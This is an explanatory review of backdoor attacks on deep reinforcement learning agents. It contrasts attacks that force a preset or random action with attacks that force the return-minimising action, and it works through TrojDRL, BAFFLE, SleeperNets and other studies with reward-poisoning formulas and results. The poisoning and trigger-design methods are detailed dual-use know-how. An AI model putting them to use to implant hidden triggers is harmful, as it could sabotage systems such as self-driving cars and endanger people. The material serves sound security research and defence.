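# Backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents: forcing a non-optimal action versus forcing the worst action

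## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and what are the two strategies?

In a backdoor attack on a reinforcement learning agent, the attacker alters part of what the agent learns from during training. The finished agent performs its task normally until it observes a particular pattern or event, called the trigger, and then misbehaves in a way the attacker chose in advance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network makes the decisions. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) described in *TrojDRL* what they believed to be the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. They adapted the idea from attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker trains a network to give a preset label to any picture with a certain mark.

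In some published attacks, the trigger makes the agent take a preset or random action. In others, it makes the agent take whichever action the attacker estimates will reduce the agent's reward the most in each situation. The difference matters because an agent acts many times in a row, and a wrong action can leave its reward unchanged or ruin the whole run, depending on when it happens.

### States, rewards and the value of an action

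Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, explain the basic concepts using a self-driving car. The state, $s$, is a set of values describing the car's situation, such as the positions of other vehicles and the colour of a traffic light. The car perceives the state through sensors, so its observations can differ from the actual state. An action, $a$, is a move such as braking or turning left. After each action the car receives a numerical reward, $r$, which might, for example, be positive if the car has moved closer to its destination and negative if it has hit a guardrail. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule the car uses to choose an action based on its observations. It gives each available action a probability, $\pi(a|s)$.

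A single reward is a poor guide to driving, because drifting towards a ditch costs nothing until the car is in it. The agent therefore learns to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards it collects from now until the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. Three further quantities rest on the return. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values, with each action weighted by the probability that the policy gives it:

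$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the amount by which an action beats that average.

Suppose the car is on a two-lane country road, with oncoming traffic to its left and a grass verge to its right. Its policy keeps to the lane nine times in ten and brakes otherwise. With some invented action values, the state looks like this:

| Action | Probability | Action value $Q$ | Advantage $A$ |
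|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 0.9 | 80 | +2 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 60 | −18 |
| Steer right, onto the verge | 0 | 10 | −68 |
| Steer left, into the traffic | 0 | −100 | −178 |

The state value is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, and subtracting it from each action value gives the last column.

Many algorithms also learn from advantages. In the actor-critic method that Kiourti and colleagues attacked, one network (the actor) holds the policy and another (the critic) estimates state values. Each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Since the advantages come from the rewards, anyone who can change the rewards that follow a certain kind of observation can change which action the agent learns to prefer there. Most of the attacks work this way. The approach works on online training, in which the agent learns by interacting with an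 environment, and on much offline training, in which it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards.

### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

A trigger can be something foreign to the environment or an unusual combination of familiar things. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) gives a driving example of each: a sticker on a stop sign, and an arrangement of traffic lights and road markings that imitates a nonexistent traffic rule.

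Usually the trigger changes only what the agent observes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *BIRD*, a method for detecting and removing backdoors, that the next state therefore depends on the real state and the action, not on the altered observation. For example, a few altered pixels in a car's camera image affect the car's movement only through the action the agent takes in response. *BACKDOORL* (2021), an attack on agents that play competitive games, is one exception. Its trigger is a series of moves by the opponent, which change the real state. The equivalent on the road would be another driver making an odd manoeuvre.

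Backdoors differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the observations of an ordinary trained agent. A perturbation exploits a sensitivity the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates one during training and later only has to show the trigger. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, another defence against backdoors, note that defences against perturbations typically assume a limit on the size of the change and train the agent to cope with anything within it, and conclude that these methods do not directly apply to backdoors. That seems right for a sticker, which can completely change a few pixels and leave the rest of the image alone.

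Ordinary data poisoning is closer to a backdoor because it also happens during training, but it can make the agent worse everywhere. Demontis and colleagues classify minimising the return, teaching the agent a policy the attacker chose, and implanting a backdoor as separate attack goals. A developer who test-drives a car that drives badly everywhere will notice, but a backdoored car can pass the test. In *BAFFLE*, an attack on offline datasets, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) assume that the developer tests the agent under normal conditions, finds that it performs well, and deploys it.

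### The attacker's two goals

Passing that test is one goal, and misbehaving on cue is the other. Kiourti and colleagues write both in terms of return. Let $R(\pi, E)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $E$, and let $\tilde{E}$ be the same environment with the trigger present. Write $\pi_n$ for a normally trained policy and $\pi_b$ for the backdoored one. Without the trigger, the two should earn almost the same:

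$$|R(\pi_n, E) - R(\pi_b, E)| < \epsilon_1$$

With the trigger, the backdoored policy should lose as much as possible:

$$\text{maximise} \quad R(\pi_n, E) - R(\pi_b, \tilde{E})$$

They add a condition on the normal policy, which should hardly react to the trigger at all:

$$|R(\pi_n, E) - R(\pi_n, \tilde{E})| < \epsilon_2$$

This last line distinguishes backdoors from adversarial perturbations. If every ordinary car swerved at the sticker, the sticker would expose a weakness that was already there, and an attacker would not need to tamper with the training.

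Other researchers define normal behaviour more strictly. For Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, a framework for attacks with preset actions, it is not enough that the two policies earn the same. They want the backdoored policy to give each action nearly the same probability as the normal one does, in every state without a trigger:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D\left(\pi_b(\cdot|s),\, \pi_n(\cdot|s)\right) \right]$$

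Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Two cars can reach the same destination equally fast by different routes, so a car could meet the condition on return but fail this one.

The larger disagreement is over the misbehaviour. Ma and colleagues tie each trigger to a target action $a^\dagger$ and maximise the probability that the agent takes it in a triggered state, written here as $s+\delta$:

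$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ \pi_b(a^\dagger \,|\, s + \delta) \right]$$

When the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, the objective is instead to minimise the distance between the agent's action and the target. Neither version of the objective includes the return. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes the same goal, which is for the agent to take the target action whenever it observes the trigger, "irrespective of consequence". The attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) also aims for one target action in every triggered state, so the goal is still current.

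Gong and colleagues set a different goal. They use a policy $\pi_w$ that tries to collect as little reward as possible, and they want the backdoored agent to imitate it whenever the trigger is present:

$$\min \; \sum_s \text{Dist}\left[\pi_b(s), \pi_n(s)\right] + \sum_s \text{Dist}\left[\pi_b(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)\right]$$

The first sum covers normal behaviour and the second covers the misbehaviour. What the agent should do under the trigger depends on what $\pi_w$ would do in that state, so the formula contains no target action.

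In all of these attacks, a single network has to meet both goals, which can conflict. *SleeperNets* calls them "competing" objectives. Ma and colleagues found that a larger reward for the target action makes the backdoor more reliable but worsens normal performance. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which implants backdoors in models that have already finished training, sets the balance with a weight between 0 and 1 on the normal-behaviour part of its formula.

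### The two strategies on the road

In the non-optimal action strategy, the trigger makes the agent take a preset or random action, whether or not that action is the most harmful one. In the worst action strategy, the trigger makes it take the action that the attacker estimates will reduce its return most, which in the simplest form means

$$a^-(s) = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The policy behind $Q$ affects the answer, but on the country road there is not much doubt about it.

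Suppose the car passes a sign with the attacker's sticker on it, and the trigger lasts for one timestep. If the target action is "steer right", the car goes onto the verge and its expected return is 10, compared with 80 for keeping to the lane. If the trigger produces a random action, with all four equally likely, the expected return is (80 + 60 + 10 − 100) / 4 = 12.5, which is close to 10, but there is a one-in-four chance of a head-on collision. Under the worst action strategy, the car steers into the traffic every time, and the expected return is −100.

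If the sticker is on a motorway with an empty exit lane on the right, steering right takes the car on a detour. On a mountain road with a drop on that side, the same preset action may be the worst one available. The harm from a preset action therefore depends heavily on where the agent meets the trigger, whereas an attacker who uses the worst action strategy wants the agent to take whichever action is worst on that road. A badly chosen preset action can even be harmless. If it were "keep to the lane", the backdoor would work perfectly on the country road without hurting anyone.

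Researchers who perturb the observations of ordinary agents had already met a similar problem. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) cites Pattanaik and colleagues (2018), who noted that merely keeping an agent from its best action does not necessarily produce a low total reward. For example, if the car in the table cannot keep to the lane, it may brake and lose only 20.

A trigger can also last longer than one timestep, in which case a single action value doesn't measure all the damage. Gong and colleagues describe the policy they want the agent to imitate by its behaviour over a whole task. In a lane-keeping task, it should drive the car out of the lane as fast as possible. In Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward, it should make the robot run backward. An attacker may therefore pursue the worst action strategy by having the agent copy a return-minimising policy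 while the trigger is present.

The strategies also need different measures of success. For a preset action, the natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action. This rate has no direct meaning for random actions or for a worst action that varies from state to state. For those attacks, a more informative measure is the return drop, which is how much return the agent loses when the trigger appears. A preset-action attack can have a 100% success rate but cause only a small return drop, as in the motorway exit example.

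### What the papers call them

"Non-optimal action strategy" and "worst action strategy" are descriptive names and do not appear to be established terms. The literature often uses similar wording more loosely. Yuan and colleagues write that backdoors force agents into "non-optimal actions", referring to all the attacks they study, including *BACKDOORL*, whose triggered behaviour comes from a policy trained to lose quickly. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) uses "sub-optimal backdoor actions" in a similarly general way. This broad usage is reasonable if read literally, since the worst action is normally non-optimal too. The two strategies differ in whether the attacker selects the action for the damage it does.

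The most common labels are "targeted" and "untargeted", but papers use "untargeted" in different ways. A targeted attack usually forces one preset action. Kiourti and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it makes the agent act at random, such as making a self-driving car steer at random. Chen and colleagues follow this usage, classifying an attack as targeted or non-targeted by whether the attacker specified the action beforehand. Gong and colleagues also call their attack untargeted, but it reduces the agent's return as far as it can. "Untargeted" can therefore refer to forcing random actions, which belongs to the non-optimal action strategy, or to minimising the return, which belongs to the worst action strategy.

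An attack's stated objective also does not always show which strategy it uses. Kiourti and colleagues' formula for the triggered environment maximises the loss of return, which resembles a definition of the worst action strategy. However, their attacks teach the agent to take a preset action or random ones, and neither directly maximises that loss.

More recent papers divide attacks into "action-level" and "policy-level". Ma and colleagues call a backdoor action-level if each trigger maps to a target action, such as a sharp turn at a critical moment, and policy-level if each trigger maps to a whole target policy. They argue that action-level backdoors are the greater threat in safety-critical settings, because the attacker can switch them on and off at particular timesteps and pursue a new objective without retraining, by changing when the trigger appears. This argument depends on the attacker's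 control over timing, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a roadside sign has much less of that control than one who can alter the camera feed.

This division only roughly matches the two strategies. Dai and colleagues give minimising the agent's return as their example of a policy-level objective, and they place both *BAFFLE* and *BACKDOORL* in that class, which fits the worst action strategy. The policy-level example from Ma and colleagues is a car that heads for a hospital when it should be going to a school. The car drives competently and takes many different actions, so no single action is preset, and none needs to be the most harmful. Both groups also classify *TrojDRL* as an action-level attack, although its untargeted version has no target action.

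*PNAct* (2025) doesn't fit the two strategies any better. It concerns safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to respect safety limits as well as collect reward. Its backdoored agent imitates the best safe policy in normal states and the best unsafe policy in triggered ones. A car with this backdoor could run red lights and arrive early without losing any of its total reward.

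## How is an agent trained to take a preset or random action?

The non-optimal action strategy begins with the attack that Kiourti and colleagues built in 2019 against agents learning to play Atari video games. They presented a revised version, with new measurements, at the Design Automation Conference in 2020. Their main example is Breakout, in which the agent slides a paddle left and right to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life whenever the ball gets past the paddle.

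### Three changes to an ordinary training loop

Kiourti and colleagues leave the design of the agent's two networks and the actor-critic algorithm alone. They interfere only with what passes between the agent and the game, at regular intervals:

1. They stamp a 3×3 patch of pixels on the top-left corner of the screen image before the agent sees it.
2. In some variants, they replace the action that the agent has chosen.
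3. They replace the reward that the game returns.

The patch is the trigger. If $s_{ij}$ is the brightness of one pixel, the agent sees

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = (1-\lambda_{ij})\, s_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is 1 for the nine pixels of the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is a shade that shows up against the background. The corner plays no part in the game, so an ordinary agent has no reason to care about it.

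The variants differ in the second and third changes:

| Variant | Action in a triggered state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preset action, strong attacker | Alternates between the target action and some other action | +1 for the target action, −1 for any other |
| Preset action, weak attacker | Whatever the agent chose | +1 for the target action, −1 for any other |
| Random action | A new action, drawn with equal probability from all those available | Always +1 |

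The game carries out the replaced action, so the strong attacker occasionally makes the agent play a bad move. The false rewards are harder to notice because they stay between −1 and 1, the normal range for these agents.

The attack's published pseudocode contains a contradiction. The main loop calls the reward-changing step only if the agent has taken the target action, so, as written, no other action ever earns the −1. The written description and the reward-changing step both require the −1 for other actions, so the condition in the main loop is presumably a mistake.

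### Why the attacker also needs punished examples

Giving the agent a reward of +1 for the target action may not be enough to teach it that action, because the agent learns from advantages, which depend on the critic's current value estimate for the state.

Suppose that the agent can expect a further return of $F$ after a triggered state, whatever it does there. If the strong attacker always forces the target action and always pays +1, every triggered state the critic sees leads to a return of $1 + F$. The critic learns to expect exactly that, and the advantage of the target action shrinks to

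$$(1 + F) - (1 + F) = 0$$

The agent has then learned that states with the patch have a high value, but very little about which action to take in them. Kiourti and colleagues likewise note that if a triggered state has a high value, every action in it looks like a good decision.

Now let the attacker force the target action half the time with a reward of +1, and other actions the other half with a reward of −1. The critic's estimate settles at the average of the two:

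$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + F) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + F) = F$$

In a triggered state, the target action has an advantage of +1 and every other action has an advantage of −1. These advantages don't shrink as the critic improves, so training on triggered states keeps pushing the agent towards the target action.

A Breakout experiment by Kiourti and colleagues supports this account. The agent did not learn the backdoor when they used only the +1 reward, but it did when they also used the −1 and altered the same number of states.

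The calculation assumes that $F$ is the same for every action, which is rarely true. In Breakout, moving the paddle the wrong way may lose the ball, and the agent then misses later rewards. A false reward of 1 can outweigh a small loss of later rewards but not a large one, so these fixed rewards can fail in other tasks.

### How rewarding everything produces random behaviour

In the random-action variant, the attacker gives every action a reward of +1. Because the attacker, not the agent, chooses the actions, this doesn't cause the problem that the −1 was there to prevent. Kiourti and colleagues explain that the high reward makes the average action look good in triggered states, so the agent learns to act almost at random.

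A short calculation shows where the randomness comes from. The actor gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. When the agent learns from an action $a$ with advantage $A$, the score of each action $b$ changes in proportion to

$$A \left( \mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi(b|\tilde{s}) \right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $b$ is the action taken and 0 otherwise. If the attacker draws $a$ uniformly from $n$ actions and the advantage is the same for all of them, the average change is

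$$A \left( \tfrac{1}{n} - \pi(b|\tilde{s}) \right)$$

As long as $A$ is positive, this raises the score of any action with a probability below $1/n$ and lowers the score of any action with a probability above it. For example, if a Breakout agent with four actions chooses one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the average push is −0.45 on the score of the most likely action and +0.15 on the score of each of the others. The average push reaches zero only when each action has a probability of 25%.

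The advantage shrinks in this variant because the critic gradually learns to predict the +1. That may be part of why this variant takes more altered states than the preset-action attack.

### The strong attacker and the weak attacker

The strong attacker can change the states the agent observes, the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. Kiourti and colleagues have in mind a company that trains agents for others, such as a cloud provider, or someone who publishes trained models online. The victim receives a finished agent and never sees the training.

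The weak attacker can change only the states and the rewards. The victim trains the agent on its own machines, in an environment that the attacker has built or tampered with, and can watch the training, so the attacker has more reason to keep the changes few and ordinary-looking. The attacker also can't force the target action and has to wait until the agent happens to choose it. This is less of a handicap early in training, when the agent tries many actions and the attacker can give a reward of −1 for each one that isn't the target.

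Even the weak attacker must be able to change the rewards, and tampering with the environment does not always make this possible. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* points out that many simulators, including the widely used robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet, return only the next state, and the victim's own code computes the reward.

Kiourti and colleagues list a weak random-action attack in their table of threat models, but they do not appear to have run one. Their procedure for the random variant always replaces the agent's action with a newly drawn one, which a weak attacker cannot do. Both versions of the work also report only one random-action result per game, but separate strong and weak results for the preset-action attack. Their claim that a backdoor is possible without changing the actions is therefore supported only by the preset-action attack.

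There is also reason to doubt that the same rewards would work for a weak attacker. If the agent chooses its own actions, it takes each action $b$ with probability $\pi(b|\tilde{s})$, and the average change in the score from a constant advantage becomes

$$A \left( \pi(b|\tilde{s}) - \pi(b|\tilde{s}) \right) = 0$$

Rewarding every action with +1 then pushes the agent in no particular direction, and the agent still learns to play well from the real consequences of its actions. Many actor-critic programs add a small bonus for varied behaviour, which might be enough to make the agent act randomly. A weak attacker could also try giving higher rewards for actions that the agent rarely picks. Either might work, but neither is the attack that Kiourti and colleagues describe.

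### How many states to alter, and when

For the preset-action attack, Kiourti and colleagues altered only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The random-action attack needed between 80,000 and 320,000 altered states, depending on the game, or 0.1% to 0.4%. In Crazy Climber, a climbing game with nine actions, altering 80,000 states meant rewarding each action about 8,900 times. The strong preset-action attack rewards its one target action about 10,000 times, so the gap between the two attacks is smaller when counted per rewarded action.

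The attack's success depended on when states were altered as well as how many. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues tried altering 20,000 states all at the beginning of training, all in the middle, or all at the end. The attack failed each time, but it succeeded when they spread the same number evenly over the run. A block of 20,000 states takes up a tiny fraction of the training, so the agent may not have time to learn the backdoor, or may lose it again during the millions of clean states that follow. With a million altered states, a little over 1% of the total, the agent failed to learn the game at all, which would reveal the attack to any victim who tested it.

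Smaller patches also required more altered states. The schedule was fixed before training began. Kiourti and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an attacker who watches the agent's progress could succeed with fewer altered states.

Training a backdoored agent takes about as much computation as training an ordinary Atari agent, because stamping nine pixels and overwriting a number once every 4,000 steps adds almost none. Kiourti and colleagues report that one run took about 2.4 hours on a machine with a desktop processor and four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards.

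### How quickly the triggered agents failed

The 2019 version covers six games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The 2020 version drops Pong. In every game, agents with the preset-action backdoor took the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. A clean agent almost always spread its choices over several actions.

To measure the harm, Kiourti and colleagues picked a random moment in a game, showed the trigger in every state from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. In Breakout, the 2019 version gives these means and standard deviations:

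| Breakout agent | States until a lost life, trigger shown | States until a lost life, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Preset action, strong attacker | 24 ± 12 | 660 ± 472 |
| Preset action, weak attacker | 26 ± 12 | 621 ± 463 |
| Random action | 20 ± 14 | 741 ± 549 |
| Clean agent | 723 ± 371 | 613 ± 364 |

The last column shows that the backdoored agents played normally when the patch was absent, since they survived about as long as the clean agent. The clean agent ignored the patch, as Kiourti and colleagues' third condition requires.

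More surprisingly, random actions did as much harm as a preset one. The random-action agent failed four states sooner, but that is only about a third of a standard deviation, so it is no evidence that random actions are worse. The 2020 version supports this, because the order is reversed there. The agent failed after an average of 24 states under the strong preset-action attack (standard deviation 15) and 32 under the random one (standard deviation 22).

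The rules of Breakout explain much of the similarity. About 20 states pass between one bounce off the paddle and the next, so an agent that loses a life after 20 to 30 states has missed either the next ball or the one after it, and could hardly fail much faster. The agent has to follow the ball closely to return it, and a paddle that repeats one action or moves at random won't do that for long. Breakout is therefore a poor game for telling the attacks apart, and probably also for showing any benefit from the worst action strategy.

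Games that forgive more mistakes show larger differences. Kiourti and colleagues give these figures in the 2020 version, again for the number of triggered states until a lost life:

| Game | Preset action, strong | Preset action, weak | Random action | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 ± 15 | 27 ± 22 | 32 ± 22 | 822 ± 300 |
| Q*bert | 34 ± 26 | 35 ± 19 | 68 ± 43 | 570 ± 202 |
| Seaquest | 33 ± 6 | 40 ± 4 | 124 ± 43 | 274 ± 128 |
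| Space Invaders | 75 ± 94 | 140 ± 93 | 102 ± 88 | 221 ± 257 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 ± 480 | 483 ± 450 | 446 ± 384 | 664 ± 479 |

In Seaquest, the agent acting at random lasted almost four times as long as the one repeating a preset action, and the gap of 91 states is about twice the larger standard deviation. In Q*bert, the random agent lasted twice as long, but the two ranges overlap. The Space Invaders results vary too much to rank the two agents. The Seaquest result is plausible because random actions are sometimes right and sometimes cancel each other out, while an agent that repeats one bad action gets neither benefit.

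Crazy Climber shows a weakness in the measure. All three backdoored agents survived for more than 400 states on average, not dramatically fewer than the clean agent. But they scored nothing in that time, and the clean agent scored 13,870. They had simply stopped making progress. The points each agent gained before losing a life therefore give a better idea of the harm:

| Game | Preset action, strong | Preset action, weak | Random action | Clean agent |
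|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 | 1 | 2 | 250 |
| Q*bert | 70 | 658 | 965 | 7,890 |
| Seaquest | 10 | 7 | 32 | 220 |
| Space Invaders | 2 | 13 | 50 | 161 |
| Crazy Climber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13,870 |

By this measure too, the agent lost most of its score under every attack. But the random-action agent kept more of its score than the strong preset-action agent did in four of the five games, and it kept nearly a third in Space Invaders. In Q*bert, where the agent scores by hopping around a pyramid of cubes, the random-action agent and the clean agent both scored about 14 points per state. The random-action agent therefore seems to have scored at the usual rate until it fell off. These rates are only a rough guide, because they are ratios of averages with a very large spread (the standard deviation of the 965 points is 1,220).

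Kiourti and colleagues conclude that the random attack is "as effective as" the preset one, with similar survival times, similar scores, or both. That holds in Breakout and Crazy Climber, but in Seaquest the agent lost a life clearly sooner under the preset attack. The comparison also depends on which action the attacker presets.

All of these tests kept the trigger on screen until the agent failed. An agent that acts at random for dozens of steps in a row is likely to fail, but it can often recover from a single random move in Breakout. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a trigger would affect the agent if it appeared only for a moment.

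### Early variants with other triggers

Other early researchers looked for triggers that were less artificial than a grey square or that lasted for less time. They still changed the rewards associated with the trigger, but most of them trained the agent to pursue a different goal instead of taking a preset or random action.

Slightly before Kiourti and colleagues' attack, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, trained an agent to cross a grid full of holes to a destination in the top-right corner while seeing only the squares next to it. If a trigger appears for a single timestep, the agent heads for the attacker's destination in the top-left corner and keeps going after the trigger has gone. It can do this because its network is an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. In some training episodes, the trigger appeared at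 a random moment, and from then on the agent earned its reward at the attacker's destination.

In a 15×15 grid with 15 holes, this agent reached the right destination in 95.9% of 1,000 runs without the trigger, compared with 98.6% for a clean agent. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 97.6% of runs. Yang and colleagues also found that the backdoor could activate without the trigger, as when the agent went to the attacker's corner in an empty 23×23 grid that it had not seen in training. They traced this to a few memory cells that seemed to store the agent's long-term goal, and they could switch its destination by changing some of those cells by hand. In the 2020 version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues cite these accidental activations to contrast their own agents with this one, and they claim only to be the first to backdoor the actor-critic algorithm they attacked.

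The game itself would never produce a grey square in the corner of the screen. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) used patterns that occur naturally in the environment, reasoning that a search for anomalies would be less likely to find them. In their LavaWorld, an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a cross or a T made of lava squares. Once the agent has seen the trigger, it earns a reward only by walking into one of those squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it.

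Ashcraft and Karra treat the normal behaviour and the misbehaviour as two tasks and train the agent on both at the same time, for example with eight clean copies of a game and two triggered ones. They found that the attack often worked when 10% to 20% of the training data was triggered. That is at least 400 times the poisoning rate of the preset-action attack on Atari, but they were not trying to keep the rate low, which matters less when the attacker supplies the whole training environment.

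They also used a greyed-out corner as the trigger in Atari Boxing, where the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and reversed the sign of the reward whenever the trigger was present. The agent averaged 52 in clean games and −60 in triggered ones. Although the trigger closely resembles Kiourti and colleagues', this agent belongs with the worst action strategy, because a reversed reward trains it to collect as little of the real reward as possible.

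Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, spread the trigger over several observations, so that no single one of them looks unusual. Their agent assigns incoming computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud. The trigger is a set of conditions on successive values $d_1, d_2, d_3, \dots$ in the stream of jobs, such as

$$d_1 - d_2 < 20 \quad \text{and} \quad d_3 - d_2 > 10$$

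A customer could activate the backdoor just by submitting a suitable series of jobs. Like the grid agent, the scheduler uses an LSTM, which lets it recognise a pattern spread over four to six observations.

Once the pattern is complete, the attacker replaces each reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, with $1 - r$ for a set number of steps, from three to seven in the main experiments. An assignment that would have earned 0.9 now earns 0.1, so the agent learns to send jobs to the wrong machines for that many steps and then return to normal behavior. This is close to the worst action strategy but not identical, because the rewards after the last altered step are unchanged, which gives the agent some reason to avoid damage that would outlast the attack. Some damage still outlasts it. When two attacks came close together, the second caused longer delays because the queues from the first had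 not yet cleared.

Yu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 97.5%. Without the trigger, the scheduler kept 97.8% of a clean agent's performance. The success rate is not comparable with the 99% to 100% in the Atari games, because it is the share of trigger appearances after which the agent performed worse by any amount, and does not depend on the agent taking a target action.

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack in which the trigger depends on what the attacker has observed so far. The attacker watches the system while it runs and decides when to disturb it, for instance by putting a motor slightly out of step. The attacker designs this trigger and the backdoored policy together to maximise a reward it chooses. Wei and colleagues contrast this attack with Kiourti and colleagues'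 preset and random actions, and note that if the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, the attack minimises the victim's return.

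## Can the attacker guarantee the target action in any task?

Kiourti and colleagues' preset-action attack worked in almost every triggered state, but they tested it only on Atari games. An agent that has learned a task well loses return whenever it takes a bad target action, so to succeed in any task, the attacker has to make that action look worthwhile to the agent no matter what it leads to.

### Why fixed rewards can fail

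Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 fail when the target action costs the agent more in later rewards than the attacker offers immediately. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has two actions in a triggered state. The target action leads to a state worth 2, and the other action leads to a state worth 10. With the attacker's rewards included, the action values are

$$Q(\text{target}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$$

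$$Q(\text{other}) = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$$

An agent that learns these values correctly will ignore the target action, even though the attacker rewards it every time and punishes the alternative.

The attacker can use larger rewards. With $+c$ and $-c$, the target action comes out ahead if

$$c + 1.8 > -c + 9$$

so any $c$ above 3.6 is enough in this state. But another state may need a larger $c$, and an attacker who fixes the value before training has to guess. *SleeperNets* includes a proof that no fixed value works in every task. For any $c$, it constructs a task in which the target action earns $c$ once and nothing afterwards. The other action costs the agent $c$ immediately but leads to a state where it collects $c$ at every later step. If the discount factor is high enough, the second option is worth more. The proof puts the threshold at 0.5. If the first later reward is already discounted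 once, as in the usual definition of return, the threshold is two thirds. Either is well below the values of around 0.99 that are common in practice.

Large rewards also distort normal behaviour. In a second constructed task, the agent can reach its goal by a fast path or by a slow one that passes through one extra state. Each state on the way has a probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate, of containing the trigger, which gives the agent a chance to earn $c$. If reaching the goal is worth $R$, the detour pays when

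$$\beta c > (1-\gamma) R$$

With a poisoning rate of 0.5% and $c$ equal to $R$, this requires a discount factor above 0.995. Raising $c$ to ten times $R$ lowers that threshold to 0.95. The attacker therefore has to choose between a reward too small to teach the backdoor and one large enough to harm the agent's performance on its task.

This happened in Car Racing, a driving game in which the target action was to turn right. With $c=5$, the fixed-reward attack in *SleeperNets* had a success rate of 18.1%, and the agent kept 96.2% of its normal return. With $c=10$, the success rate rose to 73.0%, but the agent kept only 26.6% of its return. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested 38 backdoors on six standard tasks. They varied the fixed reward and scored each agent on both normal performance and the backdoor, and no single value worked in every case.

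### Editing the episode afterwards

Part of the difficulty is that Kiourti and colleagues' attacker must change the reward immediately after inserting the trigger and seeing the agent's action, before knowing what that action will lead to. *SleeperNets* calls this an inner-loop attack because the attacker intervenes at every timestep while the agent interacts with the environment.

In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the agent finishes an episode, then edits the recorded states and rewards before the agent learns from them. The attacker can therefore see every reward that followed each action and work out how much to add or subtract. The agent never saw the trigger during the episode, so it chose the recorded actions under normal conditions.

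The SleeperNets attack uses this information to cancel the future. If $a^\dagger$ is the target action and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of the next state, the new reward in a triggered state is

$$r'_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. In the earlier example, the target action now earns a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the other action earns 0 − 9 = −9. When the agent adds the discounted value of the next state, it gets

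$$Q(\text{target}) = -0.8 + 1.8 = 1$$

$$Q(\text{other}) = -9 + 9 = 0$$

The target action would win by the same margin if it led to a state worth −1,000, because the attacker subtracts whatever comes next.

This creates a new problem one step earlier. A triggered state is now worth at most 1, so the agent would learn to avoid any normal action that might lead to one. The attacker therefore also corrects the preceding reward, where $s_t+\delta$ is the state with the trigger:

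$$r'_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \gamma V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_t + \delta)$$

If the state is normally worth 10 but only 1 with the trigger, the correction adds 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1. The agent then has no reason to avoid the state.

*SleeperNets* proves that, under these rewards, the value of any policy in a triggered state equals the probability that it takes the target action, so a policy is optimal there only if that probability is 1. It also proves that every policy has the same value in normal states as in the original task, so the best normal behaviour does not change. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to a single normal state, and that the attacker knows the value of the agent's current policy in every state.

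No real attacker knows those values. The practical attack estimates each one by adding up the discounted rewards that the agent actually collected in the rest of the episode. It also has two adjustable settings, $c$ and $\alpha$:

$$r'_t = c\,\mathbb{1}[a_t = a^\dagger] - \alpha \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

The attacker subtracts the full estimate when $\alpha = 1$, as in the theory, and nothing when $\alpha = 0$, which makes the changes to the reward smaller and less noticeable.

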